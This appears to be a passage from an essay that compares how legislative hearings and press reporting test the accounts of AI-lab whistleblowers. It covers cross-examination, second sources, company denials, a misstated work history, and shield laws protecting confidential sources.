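Nobody cross-examines a legislative witness the way a lawyer would in court. A lawyer for Anthropic might have asked Coxon how many code reviews he had seen in his four months there, and how many were outside his own team. OpenAI's lawyer could have asked Saunders whether he had told anyone about the vulnerabilities. Good answers would have made the witnesses' claims much stronger. By contrast, when Zico Kolter testified about OpenAI's safety committee at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, lawyers for both sides could question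 him.

### What reporters do better

A careful reporter usually looks for a second source, but hearings seldom provide one. Fortune relied on half a dozen people when it reported in 2024 that OpenAI had never fulfilled its pledge of computing power. Saunders and Toner each gave one person's account in their sworn statements, and the senators made no visible attempt to find others who could confirm the new parts.

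Reporters can also learn facts that no single insider could know. Turner had persuaded Dean and several colleagues to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. He could see the effect inside Google but not in Washington, so in his essay he quoted The New York Times. A former official had told the newspaper that the signatures added to some officials' worries about relying on Google.

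Newspapers normally ask the company for its side before they publish, so readers see the accusation and the denial together. At the 2024 Senate hearing, nobody was there to deny the accusations. Some denials are false, as Microsoft's about the India test appears to have been, but a false denial is also evidence.

Press coverage can misstate a former employee's work history. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, refers to what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but he had spent those three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, only about four months of them at Anthropic. The difference matters when judging how much he could know about Anthropic's habits. Witnesses usually give their own work history at the start of a hearing, which makes this error less likely.

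The clearest advantage of the press is anonymity. New York's shield law, section 79-h of the Civil Rights Law, protects journalists from having to reveal confidential sources, and California's constitution offers similar protection. Federal protection is weaker. An employer can still identify and fire the source of a leak, but a public witness cannot be anonymous at all. This helps to explain why the critics who testified at these hearings were former employees. Current staff know more about what a company is doing now, and they have told the public about its failings mainly through reporters or their own posts.

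Officials can try to close that gap. Before the council hearing, Menin invited current as well as former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", Chen reported. The public would have nothing to read from a confidential conversation, but the council could learn from it which records to request. A company would then have to answer for its own documents without knowing which employees had pointed to them.
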